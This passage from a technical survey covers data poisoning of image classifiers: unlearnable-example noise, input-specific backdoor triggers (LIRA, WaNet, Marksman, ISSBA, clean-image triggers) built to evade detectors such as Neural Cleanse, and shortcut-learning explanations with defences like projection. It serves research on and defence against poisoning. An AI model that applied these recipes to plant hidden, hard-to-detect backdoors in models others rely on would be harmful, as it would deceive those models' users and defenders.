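| Training data for the victim | Segmentation overlap (%) | Scene recognition (%) | Keypoint error |
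|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.1 | 71.0 | 3.1 |
| UnSeg, interactive segmentation | 36.6 | 68.9 | 4.9 |
| MCT-UEG, interactive segmentation | 21.5 | 45.2 | 16.5 |
| UnSeg, mixed tasks | 9.2 | 61.9 | 5.5 |
| MCT-UEG, mixed tasks | 7.5 | 33.0 | 22.5 |

Even for segmentation, UnSeg did little on these images until it had trained on the mixed tasks. That experiment also used different training images and a different surrogate, so the variety of tasks may not fully explain the improvement. MCT-UEG did better throughout, but a network trained on images poisoned by its best version still recognised a third of the scenes. The extra steps lengthened training by only about 10%, from 29.2 to 32.1 hours on four graphics cards. Removing the test on a second task raised scene recognition accuracy from 45.2% to 57.0%, and removing the sensitivity term raised it to 54.0%, so both parts made the noise more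 effective.

### Searching inside a generative model

A poisoner can also use a generative model without training it to produce noise. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, start with a pretrained diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a semantic code of 512 numbers and a second code that holds the fine detail. A decoder turns both codes back into a picture by removing noise in several steps. DiffUE changes the semantic code and leaves the detail code alone:

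min over θ of Σ min over δ of L(f(D(E(x) + δ, r); θ), y)

E computes the semantic code, r is the detail code, D is the decoder, and δ is now a change to the code instead of the pixels. The altered pictures differ from the originals in natural-looking ways, such as slightly different lighting.

DiffUE still optimises δ separately for each new image, so it saves no computation there. It takes ten gradient steps for every update of the surrogate, and each step passes through the decoder. The usual pixel budget doesn't apply directly, because Meerza and colleagues capped the change to the code instead. They chose the cap by checking 2,000 samples per dataset, aiming for a pixel change of at most 4/255. The check perturbed only 50 of the 512 numbers, so it estimates the pixel change but can't guarantee that it stays within 4/255.

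A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by DiffUE reached 10.8% accuracy, close to the 12.0% with ordinary error-minimising noise. But under adversarial training, accuracy was 17.1% with DiffUE and 77.0% with error-minimising noise. The DiffUE images also looked better. In a study with 56 photographers, digital artists and other content creators, participants considered 98.5% of them usable, the same share as for the originals, compared with 56.5% of the images with error-minimising noise.

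## How are backdoor triggers made to differ from image to image?

A network that computes noise for each picture can also compute a backdoor trigger for each picture. Attackers may want this because a defender can search for a fixed trigger. Suppose one small patch makes a model label every image "airplane". A defender who has the model but not the training data can look, class by class, for the smallest patch that turns all images into that class. For most classes this patch has to be large, since it must outweigh whatever the image shows, but for "airplane" a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, scores how unusually small the smallest patch is and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that most of the main defences at the time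 relied on all poisoned images having the same trigger.

### Trigger functions

A trigger function T takes a clean image and returns the triggered version. If the attack works, the classifier f satisfies

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = η(y)

for an image x with the correct label y. The function η gives the attacker's label. In an all-to-one attack, this is the same class for every image. In an all-to-all attack, it depends on the true class, as when BadNets made each stamped digit the next one up.

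The BadNets trigger function stamps a patch with the same mask and pattern on every image x. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes such patches and fixed-pattern blends from "dynamic" triggers, which depend on the input. The general definition of a trigger function also covers warps, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) deliberately does not tie the definition to any one measure of size.

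*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trained a generator of varying triggers together with the model under attack. The triggers did not depend on the image, so a trigger that worked on one image would also work on others.

### A trigger for one image only

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) tried to tie each trigger to its own image. One network generates a mask for the image, and another generates the pattern that fills it. Nguyen and Tran trained the mask network first and froze it, then trained the pattern network together with the classifier.

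Giving g the image is not enough, because g can ignore it and return the same pattern every time. The diversity loss discourages this:

L_div = ‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

Here x and x' are two different training images. The loss is large when different images get similar patterns.

Patterns that look different could still be interchangeable, however. If the classifier reacted to anything in the generator's style, a defender would need to find only one trigger. Nguyen and Tran therefore add images that carry the wrong trigger. Each time a training image comes up, the procedure does one of three things at random:

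- With probability 0.1, it adds the image's own trigger and uses the target label.
- With probability 0.1, it adds another image's trigger and keeps the correct label.
- Otherwise, it leaves the image and label alone.

The classifier's loss on these images, L_cla, and the diversity loss add up to the full objective:

L_total = L_cla + λ·L_div, with λ = 1

The table gives the results on test images in percent. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

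| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The triggers are mostly but not completely tied to their images. On CIFAR-10, a borrowed trigger still lowers accuracy by more than six points.

Both additions were necessary. Without the wrong-trigger images, accuracy with a borrowed trigger was only about 10% on CIFAR-10, as would be expected if nearly every image got the target label, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class. This model's Neural Cleanse score was 9.43. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for all images, so the classifier had to learn both the target label and the correct label for the same input. Training failed, and all three accuracies stayed at 10%. With neither addition,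 the result was an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger. Even the full method may not remove the original weakness, as *DeBackdoor* found that varying triggers leave a fixed one behind.

### Training the trigger and the classifier together

The Input-Aware patterns are easy to see. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, used generated noise instead:

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.005, or about 1.3/255. The generator's weights ξ and the classifier's weights θ come from a two-level problem:

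min over θ of Σ [α·L(f(x; θ), y) + β·L(f(T(x; ξ*(θ)); θ), η(y))]

ξ*(θ) = argmin over ξ of Σ L(f(T(x; ξ); θ), η(y))

The first line trains the classifier on clean and triggered images, with equal weights α and β. The second line finds the generator whose triggers work best on that classifier. Both networks lower the loss on triggered images, so they mostly cooperate, unlike the competing networks in a GAN, to which Doan and colleagues compare the method. This helps explain why such faint noise is enough, since the generator learns to produce noise that affects the classifier, and the classifier learns to respond to it more strongly.

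Updating both the generator and the classifier at every step made training unstable, so, as in DeepConfuse, a second copy of the generator collects the updates and replaces the first only after a full pass through the data. After 50 passes, only the classifier continues to train.

The all-to-one attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy was about the same as for a normally trained model. The all-to-all attack reached only 59% on Tiny ImageNet. This reflects the network's limited accuracy on the dataset, which was 58% on clean images, more than a weakness in the trigger, because the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one.

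Forty people who knew how the attack works tried to tell 25 traffic signs from their triggered copies. They were wrong 50.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The error rate was 7.4% for visible patches.

Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for noise budgets between 0.001 and 0.1, but the faintest noise could be hard to use outside an experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and ordinary image files store only whole levels. Saving the triggered image would round the noise away, so the attacker would have to pass unrounded numbers directly to the model.

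### Choosing the class at test time

In LIRA, the attacker fixes the target label before training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker choose any class c for any image when using the model. The generator receives the class as a second input, and the aim is

f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c, where T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

The classifier again learns from clean and triggered images. The generator's own objective has an extra term:

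min over ξ of Σ [L(f(T(c, x; ξ)), c) − β‖g(c, x)‖₂], with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ 0.05

During training, c is always a wrong class for the image x. Subtracting the noise's L2 size rewards the generator for spreading noise over the whole image, while the L-infinity limit keeps the change to each pixel small. This limit is about 13/255, ten times LIRA's.

Giving every class its own fixed trigger is a simpler way to get the same choice. Doan and colleagues tried this with patches, reflections and warps. The next table shows attack success rates in percent when 10% of the training data are poisoned.

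| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marksman | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| One patch per class | 48.7 | 37.6 | 0.3 |
| One reflection per class | 73.0 | 80.2 | 13.7 |
| One warp per class | 30.8 | 1.2 | 37.6 |

With 200 classes, each patch appears on only about 0.05% of the training images, which probably leaves too few examples to learn from. When half the data were poisoned, the patches succeeded 95.1% of the time on Tiny ImageNet and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.8 points, compared with 0.7 for Marksman. A shared generator seems to make many triggers easier to learn together.

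### Changing pixels by one level

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, dealt with the rounding problem directly. Their triggers change each pixel value by −1, 0 or +1 on the scale of 256 brightness levels. The generator, a U-Net, doesn't output these changes itself. For each value, it outputs a probability p₋ of subtracting 1 and a probability p₊ of adding 1. Both are at most 0.5. The attacker then draws a random number n between 0 and 1 and applies this rule:

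- Subtract 1 if n < p₋.
- Add 1 if n > 1 − p₊.
- Otherwise, leave the value unchanged.

Suppose a generator that outputs changes directly gives a change of 0.3 for each of 1,000 pixel values. Rounding turns every 0.3 into 0, and the pattern disappears. Sampling with p₊ = 0.3 instead adds 1 to about 300 of the values, so the average change is still about 0.3 and every value remains a whole number.

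A tiny change in p₊ usually doesn't change the result of the sampling rule, so the gradient is usually zero and the generator can't learn from it. Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a small three-layer network to imitate the rule smoothly, then froze it and passed the generator's gradients through it.

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_cls + α·L_feat + β·L_num

L_cls is the usual loss on clean and triggered images. L_feat is the squared distance between the features of a triggered image and the average features of the target class. L_num counts the values that the trigger changes; without it, the trigger changed almost half of them.

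On traffic signs enlarged to 128×128 pixels, the attack succeeded 99.87% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97.61%, compared with 98.06% for normal training. The trigger changed 0.73% of the values, or about 360 of 49,152. Its L2 size was about 0.07, less than a twentieth of the change needed to turn one black pixel white. On CelebA faces, the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time, and the trigger changed 2.13% of the values. A new random draw gives the same image a different trigger, and Zhong and colleagues found that triggers from different draws worked about equally well.

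### A fixed warp

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used no generator. They place a 4×4 grid of control points over the image, draw a random shift for each point, and interpolate between the points to get a smooth warping field M. The trigger function is then

T(x) = W(x, M)

where W moves the image content according to M. The attacker draws M once and uses it on every image, in training and at test.

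The pixel changes still differ from image to image, because warping hardly affects a clear sky but can change many values along the edge of a wing. This may be why *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 20 backdoor attacks, classifies WaNet's trigger as sample-specific, like those of LIRA and Input-Aware. The trigger counts as fixed only if one compares the warping fields rather than the pixels.

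A classifier trained only on clean and warped images learned small pixel artefacts of the warping instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran solved this much as they had in the Input-Aware attack. They warped a tenth of the images with the warp M and gave them the target label. They warped another fifth with a randomly disturbed version of M and kept the correct labels.

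Nguyen and Tran trained eight models on CIFAR-10, each with its own random warping field. On average, clean accuracy was 94.42% and attack success was 99.40%. With disturbed fields, the models still classified 93.16% of the images correctly. The attack also succeeded on 96% of 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran showed on a screen and photographed with a phone. A change of one brightness level would probably not survive being photographed. However, people noticed the warp more often than LIRA's noise, and gave wrong answers 28.0% of the time in the same kind of traffic-sign test.

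### Who has to control the training

In all five attacks, the attacker trains the model and hands it over to the victim. This setup is plausible when the victim downloads a finished model or pays someone else to train one. Zhong and colleagues, for example, assume a cloud service that receives the victim's data and chosen architecture and returns a trained classifier. The setup doesn't fit an attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset.

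Li and colleagues showed that a trigger can vary between images without such control. Their attack, ISSBA, uses steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder hides a short text, such as the name of the target class, as faint noise that depends on the image. A decoder learns to recover the text, so the encoder has to leave a readable signal. Once both networks are trained, the attacker uses the encoder to poison some images and gives them the target label, but does not interfere with the victim's training. Zhong and colleagues tested ISSBA with 10% poisoned data and measured a success rate of 99.98% on traffic signs. ISSBA's noise was much stronger than their own, changing each value by about five brightness levels on average.

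| Attack | Trigger | Access in the original design |
|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | Generated pattern and mask | Control of training |
| LIRA | Generated noise | Control of training |
| Marksman | Generated noise for a chosen class | Control of training |
| Zhong and colleagues | Sampled changes of one level | Control of training |
| WaNet | Fixed warp | Control of training |
| ISSBA | Hidden text | Poisoned data only |

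*IBD-PSC* (2024) and Wu and colleagues both classify Input-Aware, WaNet and ISSBA this way. Control seems less essential for WaNet, since its warping field doesn't depend on the classifier. An attacker could warp pictures in advance and supply them with the chosen labels.

Wu and colleagues list Marksman under both kinds of access, and an experiment by Doan and colleagues supports this. They trained the generator together with a ResNet, froze it, and used it to poison CIFAR-10 data for a new VGG-11 network. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, although the generator had never trained with the VGG-11. The attacker still has to train a surrogate, but no longer needs to control the victim's training. Doan and colleagues suspect that the generator learns something close to adversarial noise, which often transfers between networks. If so, some of the triggers might also fool a network trained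 on clean data, and the success rate would overstate how much the poisoning contributes.

### Triggers that are already in the data

An attacker who labels data for someone else may be unable to change the pictures. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature that some pictures already have, such as a certain background colour, as the trigger. The attacker relabels a few of these pictures as the target class. At test time, a generator adds the feature to other pictures.

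Earlier attacks of this kind noticeably lowered clean accuracy. If an annotator relabels the 5% of training pictures that share a natural feature, about 5% of clean test pictures will have it too, and the model will tend to misclassify them. To do less harm, the attacker has to relabel fewer pictures, so the feature must be very easy to learn. Xu and colleagues set three conditions:

- Existence: the feature occurs naturally in the training pictures.
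- Separability: a model can easily tell pictures with the feature from those without it.
- Irrelevancy: the feature has nothing to do with the classes the model is meant to learn.

Their network, C-InfoGAN, has a part for each condition. A generator G receives a picture x, its label y and a switch c, which is 1 for "with the feature" and 0 for "without". A discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes G towards features that real pictures have. A recognition network Q tries to guess c from the generated picture, which pushes G to make the two kinds easy to tell apart. The generator and discriminator both receive the label, while c is chosen independently of it, so the feature should not depend on the class. The loss is

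L = L_GAN + λ·L_info, with L_info = −E[log Q(c | G(x, c))]

After training, Q scores the real pictures, and the attacker relabels those with the highest scores. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker runs a picture through G with c = 1.

Across six datasets, relabeling 0.5% of the pictures gave an average attack success rate of 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. An earlier method needed to change 10% of the labels to reach a success rate of 50.9%, and it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The table shows how the success rate, in percent, changed when Xu and colleagues removed parts of the design.

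| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% relabeled | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 45.9 |
| Without the discriminator | 9.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Without the recognition loss | 42.9 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 1.3 |
| Without the labels | 98.9 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 34.6 |

Without the discriminator, the generator made adversarial noise that fooled Q but did not occur in real pictures, so relabeling could not teach the victim model that noise. Without the recognition loss, the researchers chose the feature by hand and relabeled the darkest pictures. Labels affected the success rate least, but their main purpose is to protect clean accuracy, which the table doesn't report.

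The attack also worked when the annotator saw only a tenth of the training data, with success rates of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100. It was less successful than an older method on photographs with several labels each. On one such collection, C-InfoGAN succeeded 67.5% of the time and the older method 87.5%. But the older method reduced the model's average precision on the attacked class to 74.8%, compared with 93.5% for C-InfoGAN, so a victim who checked that class would be more likely to notice it.

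## Why does a model learn the perturbation instead of the image?

A clean-image backdoor needs a feature that a network can learn from very few pictures. Ease of learning is also the usual explanation for availability attacks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data but fail under other conditions. In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did no better than chance when the shapes moved.

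Shape and position predicted the labels equally well in the training pictures, so the network learned whichever rule was easier. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual classification loss does little to make a network keep learning once it has a simple predictor, and the training algorithm, gradient descent, tends towards simple functions. A poisoner can exploit this by adding a faint pattern that matches the label to every training image.

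### A linear example

Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Suppose the content of each picture comes down to one number a, which is either +1 or −1 and matches y in 80% of the pictures. The poisoner adds 8/255 × y, or about ±0.031, to each of 3,072 pixel values. At any one pixel the noise is about 32 times weaker than a, but it always matches the label. A linear classifier computes the score

s = u·a + Σ wⱼnⱼ

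where nⱼ is the noise in pixel value j, and predicts the class from the sign of s. All weights start at zero, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)).

The first gradient step, of size η, changes each weight by η/2 times the average of y times the number that the weight multiplies. For a, this average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so u becomes 0.3η. Each noise weight becomes only 0.0157η, but there are 3,072 of them. Together they raise y·s for every picture by

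3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.0157η ≈ 1.5η

The content raises y·s by 0.3η in 80% of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3η in the other 20%. After a single step, the noise therefore counts five times as much as the content, and the classifier classifies every training picture correctly, including those whose content points to the wrong class.

As training continues, the noise weights can grow without limit, because larger weights lower the loss on every picture. The weight u approaches only about 0.69, half of the 1.39 it would reach on clean pictures. If a picture of one class then carries the other class's noise, the model assigns it to the class that matches the noise.

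The example favours the noise by representing the content as one number, whereas real objects also spread over many pixels. It also doesn't reproduce the large drop in test accuracy. A clean test picture has no noise, so the classifier relies on u alone and is still right 80% of the time. Linear classifiers trained on real images also lose little accuracy. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 they reached 39.1% when trained on clean images and between 32.1% and 36.6% when trained with one of four kinds of noise. With the same four kinds, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.5% to between 10.0% and 24.2%.

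A deep network probably loses more because it isn't given a number like a and has to build its own detectors for fur or wings, layer by layer. Only the remaining training loss drives it to build them, so if the noise removes most of that loss in the first few passes over the data, the network may never finish.

### Noise that a linear classifier can read

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property shared by different kinds of poisoning noise. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. The classifier fitted 100% of the noise from DeepConfuse, neural tangent attacks, error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% of ordinary error-maximising noise. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

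Linear separability could have been a side effect, so Yu and colleagues also made noise designed only to be linearly separable. They gave each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points near that corner, and enlarged each coordinate into an 8×8 block of pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise classified 13.5% of clean images correctly. Making the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

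Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate random number for every pixel instead of one per 8×8 block, the victim's accuracy remained high under ordinary crops and flips. A crop shifts the picture by a few pixels, which scrambles a pattern that changes at every pixel but leaves most of each block in place. The pattern must therefore still be easy to learn after the victim's data augmentation.

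### Learning speed

If shortcuts work by lowering the loss early, noise that a network learns sooner should do more harm. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, using 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 100 passes, then compared how soon the training loss fell below 0.5 with the highest clean test accuracy the network reached at any point.

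Faster learning was associated with lower peak accuracy. Some of the noise was random and the same for all images of a class. One design divides the image into flat coloured blocks, and the other combines a few low-frequency waves of brightness and colour. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| 4 blocks | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 blocks | 24.5 | 20.3 |
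| 64 blocks | 33.2 | 13.0 |
| 1,024 blocks (one per pixel) | 66.6 | 11.6 |
| Slow waves, 3×3 frequencies | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Slow waves, 8×8 frequencies | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.2 | 19.2 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.3 | 8.2 |

Four random blocks had a lower peak than any of the optimised noise. A single block did little, partly because each of its three colour channels can only go up or down by 8/255. That gives eight possible colours for ten classes, so some classes must share one.

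Peak and final accuracy can be far apart. Error-maximising noise had the lowest final accuracy, but a victim who stopped training at the eighth pass would have had a model seven times as accurate. Final accuracy with this noise also depends on the number of gradient steps. It was 61.8% with 10 steps, 11.6% with 100 and 8.2% with 250, which helps to explain why Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues disagreed about the noise.

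A perturbation that fools a trained network isn't necessarily easy for a new network to learn. One poison changed the colours of each image by applying the same smooth function to every pixel in it, and a ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassified 95% of the resulting images. A network trained on those images still reached 86.9% accuracy.

### What a poisoned network still knows

The simplest version of the shortcut explanation implies that a poisoned network learns nothing useful about the images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested this by saving a ResNet-18 after every pass through poisoned CIFAR-10 data, then training a new last layer on 5,000 clean images with the other layers frozen. If the frozen layers had learned only the noise, accuracy should have been no higher than the 36.0% reached with a network of random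 weights.

The table below gives clean test accuracy in percent. The middle column is the best result with a new last layer, from any point in training. The last column shows results for a separate method that tries to remove the noise before training.

| Noise | Ordinary training | New last layer | Noise removed by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 8.0 | 70.0 | 14.7 |
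| Autoregressive | 13.8 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| Neural tangent | 40.8 | 57.1 | 82.2 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6 | 39.6 | 65.2 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5 | 34.1 | 90.0 |
| Random, class-wise | 10.0 | 66.8 | 90.4 |
| Separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.8 | 43.3 | 88.0 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.4 | 47.7 | 87.9 |

With error-maximising noise, the frozen layers became more useful throughout training, even though the network's own accuracy fell below chance. That fits the earlier explanation that this noise consists of real features with the wrong labels. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and then deteriorated. Networks trained with error-minimising noise had the fewest useful features to recover.

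The new last layer is of little use as an attack on protected data. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, and it reached 82.6% accuracy. Anyone with that many clean images could do better by ignoring the poisoned ones. The last-layer experiment matters more for privacy, since a model can have low test accuracy and still hold information about pictures whose owners thought they were protected.

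### Noise that a linear classifier cannot read

Autoregressive noise is the clearest exception to linear separability. In the 2023 tests, a linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of it, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on this noise failed almost completely. Small sliding filters can detect the rule behind each class, so the noise is still easy for a convolutional network to learn.

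Whether a perturbation works as a shortcut therefore depends on the architecture. Zhu and colleagues trained several networks on images with autoregressive noise. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 17.4%, while a network with three fully connected layers scored 62.0%, about the same as with clean images. The fully connected network has no sliding filters, so it could not use the noise.

### Removing what a linear classifier finds

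The projection method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turns linear separability against the poisoner:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for a few passes. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
2. Replace the columns of W with ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions. These form the matrix Q.
3. Replace every image x with x − QQᵀx and train the real network on the results.

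The last step removes the part of the image that lies along the ten directions. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (1, 2), and the classifier has found a single direction, q = (0.6, 0.8). The image's part along q is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2q from the image leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no part along q.

The method works best on class-wise noise, because the columns of W then look like the noise itself. For One-Pixel Shortcut, the classifier finds the altered pixels. The method works badly on error-maximising noise, where the columns look much like those of a classifier trained on clean images. It also removes true image content along with the noise, so it lowers accuracy even on clean images, from 94.4% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where it removes a hundred directions, clean accuracy drops from 74.1% to 26.8%.

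The result for autoregressive noise is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues applied the same method and reported 84.7%, compared with 13.0% in the original test. The two teams may have scaled the noise differently, but neither paper settles the question.

A victim might also try subtracting each class's average image, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that this leaves accuracy at about 13%. The average contains a blurred picture of the class as well as the noise, so subtracting it removes the noise but adds a new class-wise pattern.

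### Building the noise with a linear classifier

If deep networks fall for patterns that a linear classifier can read, the poisoner may not need a deep surrogate. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, train a linear classifier f on the clean images and then look for the δ that minimises

λ·CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ)·KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

CE, the usual classification loss, is small when f predicts the correct class from δ alone. KL measures how far the prediction for x − δ is from giving every class the same probability, so minimising the second term makes x − δ hard for f to classify. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and publish x − δ. For a linear model, the method resembles error-maximising noise because it subtracts a pattern that f associates with the correct class.

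Computing the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for class-targeted error-maximising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 12.8% accuracy. Accuracy was just over 2% on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues then moved the noise to other images, as Wu and colleagues had done with One-Pixel Shortcut. When they added it to clean test images, the network predicted the noise's label 96.4% of the time. The figure was 99.5% for autoregressive noise, but only 18% for a variant of error-minimising noise that uses an adversarially trained surrogate. That variant also reduces accuracy to about 23%, so a transferable link between noise and label can't fully explain every poison.

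The title refers to the broader hypothesis that poisoning noise makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. To test it, Liu and colleagues attacked trained models with a single step that moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This attack works especially well on models that are close to linear. When half of the training images had the new noise, a step of 1/255 lowered the model's accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for a model trained on the clean half alone. Seven other kinds of noise also made models more vulnerable.

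Vulnerability to this attack is weak evidence that a network has become linear, because a model that relies on faint patterns should be easy to fool with them whether or not it is linear. Autoregressive noise had nearly the largest effect, even though a linear classifier cannot learn it. A deep network that had merely become linear should also do about as well as a linear classifier, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues, deep networks did worse with all four kinds of noise.

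### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on linearity. They pass a clean image and its poisoned copy through the victim's network and compare the features Z and Z'. Their mutual information is

I(Z, Z') = E[log (p(z, z') / (p(z)·p(z')))]

Mutual information is zero if the features of one copy reveal nothing about those of the other. In the experiments, it was 0.675 for harmless random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise, 0.587 for error-maximising noise and 0.562 for autoregressive noise. Across ten kinds of noise, a larger drop in mutual information mostly went with a larger drop in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). Both drops grew with the depth of the network.

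If all poisoned cats have almost the same features, you can't tell from the features which cat picture they came from, so mutual information is low. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the features within each class cluster more tightly. Their new method, MI-UE, therefore adjusts the noise until the features of same-class images point in the same direction. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 9.95% accuracy, and 10.5% when the budget was only 4/255. At that smaller budget, accuracy was 40.1% with Fowl and colleagues' noise.

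The method works well, but the explanation for it is less certain. Zhu and colleagues prove that lower mutual information raises an upper limit on the victim's error, but a higher limit does not mean a higher error. One of their comparisons also counts against a simple link between mutual information and accuracy. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by almost the same amount in ordinary training (0.072) and adversarial training (0.073), but accuracy fell by 70 points in the first and by half a point in the second. Mutual information may be better at describing how a successful shortcut changes the features than at explaining why the network learns the shortcut.

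### Several tasks at once

A pattern that identifies a class contains no information about how far away each part of a scene is. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained a network with shared layers on four Taskonomy tasks: recognising scenes, finding keypoints, estimating depth and dividing the picture into regions. Error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and One-Pixel Shortcut all had about as little effect as random noise. Performance was nearly normal even on scene recognition, where a class pattern should help the poisoning work.

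The shortcut explanation can account for this. Since the noise doesn't lower the loss on depth or keypoints, the shared layers still have to learn what is in the picture, and scene recognition can then use the same features. Ye and colleagues suggest that conflicts between the tasks are the main cause and regard shortcuts as only one factor. Noise can be trained for several tasks, as MCT-UEG showed, but it then has to contain more than a mark for the class.

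Ye and colleagues also propose a measure based on training itself. For the weights θₗ of one layer, they find the largest change in training loss that a small shift v can cause:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)|

A small value means the loss is flat around the current weights, so further updates achieve little. The ratio is the number of weight groups with values above a threshold, divided by the same count for a clean model. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.19 for error-minimising noise and 0.16 for One-Pixel Shortcut, which fits the idea that learning stops early. It was 1.64 for error-maximising noise, where the network keeps learning the wrong thing. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, DeepConfuse noise had a ratio of 1.83 although the victim's accuracy was only 5%, so the ratio cannot replace measuring accuracy.

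### Where the explanation stops

The shortcut explanation fits class-wise noise, error-minimising noise and One-Pixel Shortcut best. It also fits DeepConfuse, since a classifier could identify the class from the noise alone. Error-maximising noise is easy to learn too, but much of its harm comes from attaching real features to wrong labels. Targeted poisoning by feature collision or gradient matching works by a different mechanism. Only a few training images are perturbed, their perturbations need not share a pattern, and the test image is not perturbed.

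A backdoor resembles a shortcut, but its training set contains both clean and triggered images. In the linear example, suppose only 1% of the images carry the noise. The noise weights do nothing for the other 99%, so u rises to 1.39, just as in clean training. The noise weights also keep growing until the noise outweighs the content wherever it appears. The model is then as accurate as before on clean images and classifies the rest by their noise. An availability attack works because the pattern is missing at test time, whereas a backdoor attack requires the attacker to add it.

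Backdoors with false labels differ more from ordinary shortcuts than clean-label backdoors do, because false labels leave the patch as the only useful feature. In a clean-label backdoor, the model can still use the object to predict the label.

Clean images limit availability attacks for the same reason that they keep a backdoored model accurate. Liu and colleagues measured the average training gradients of clean and perturbed images and found them nearly perpendicular. If a share α of the images is perturbed, a small training step of size η then changes the loss on the clean images by about

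−η(1 − α)‖∇L_clean‖²

The perturbed images slow learning from the clean ones but don't misdirect it. When 40% of CIFAR-10 was left clean, a ResNet-18 trained on only the clean images reached 88.6% accuracy, and adding the perturbed 60% made almost no difference.

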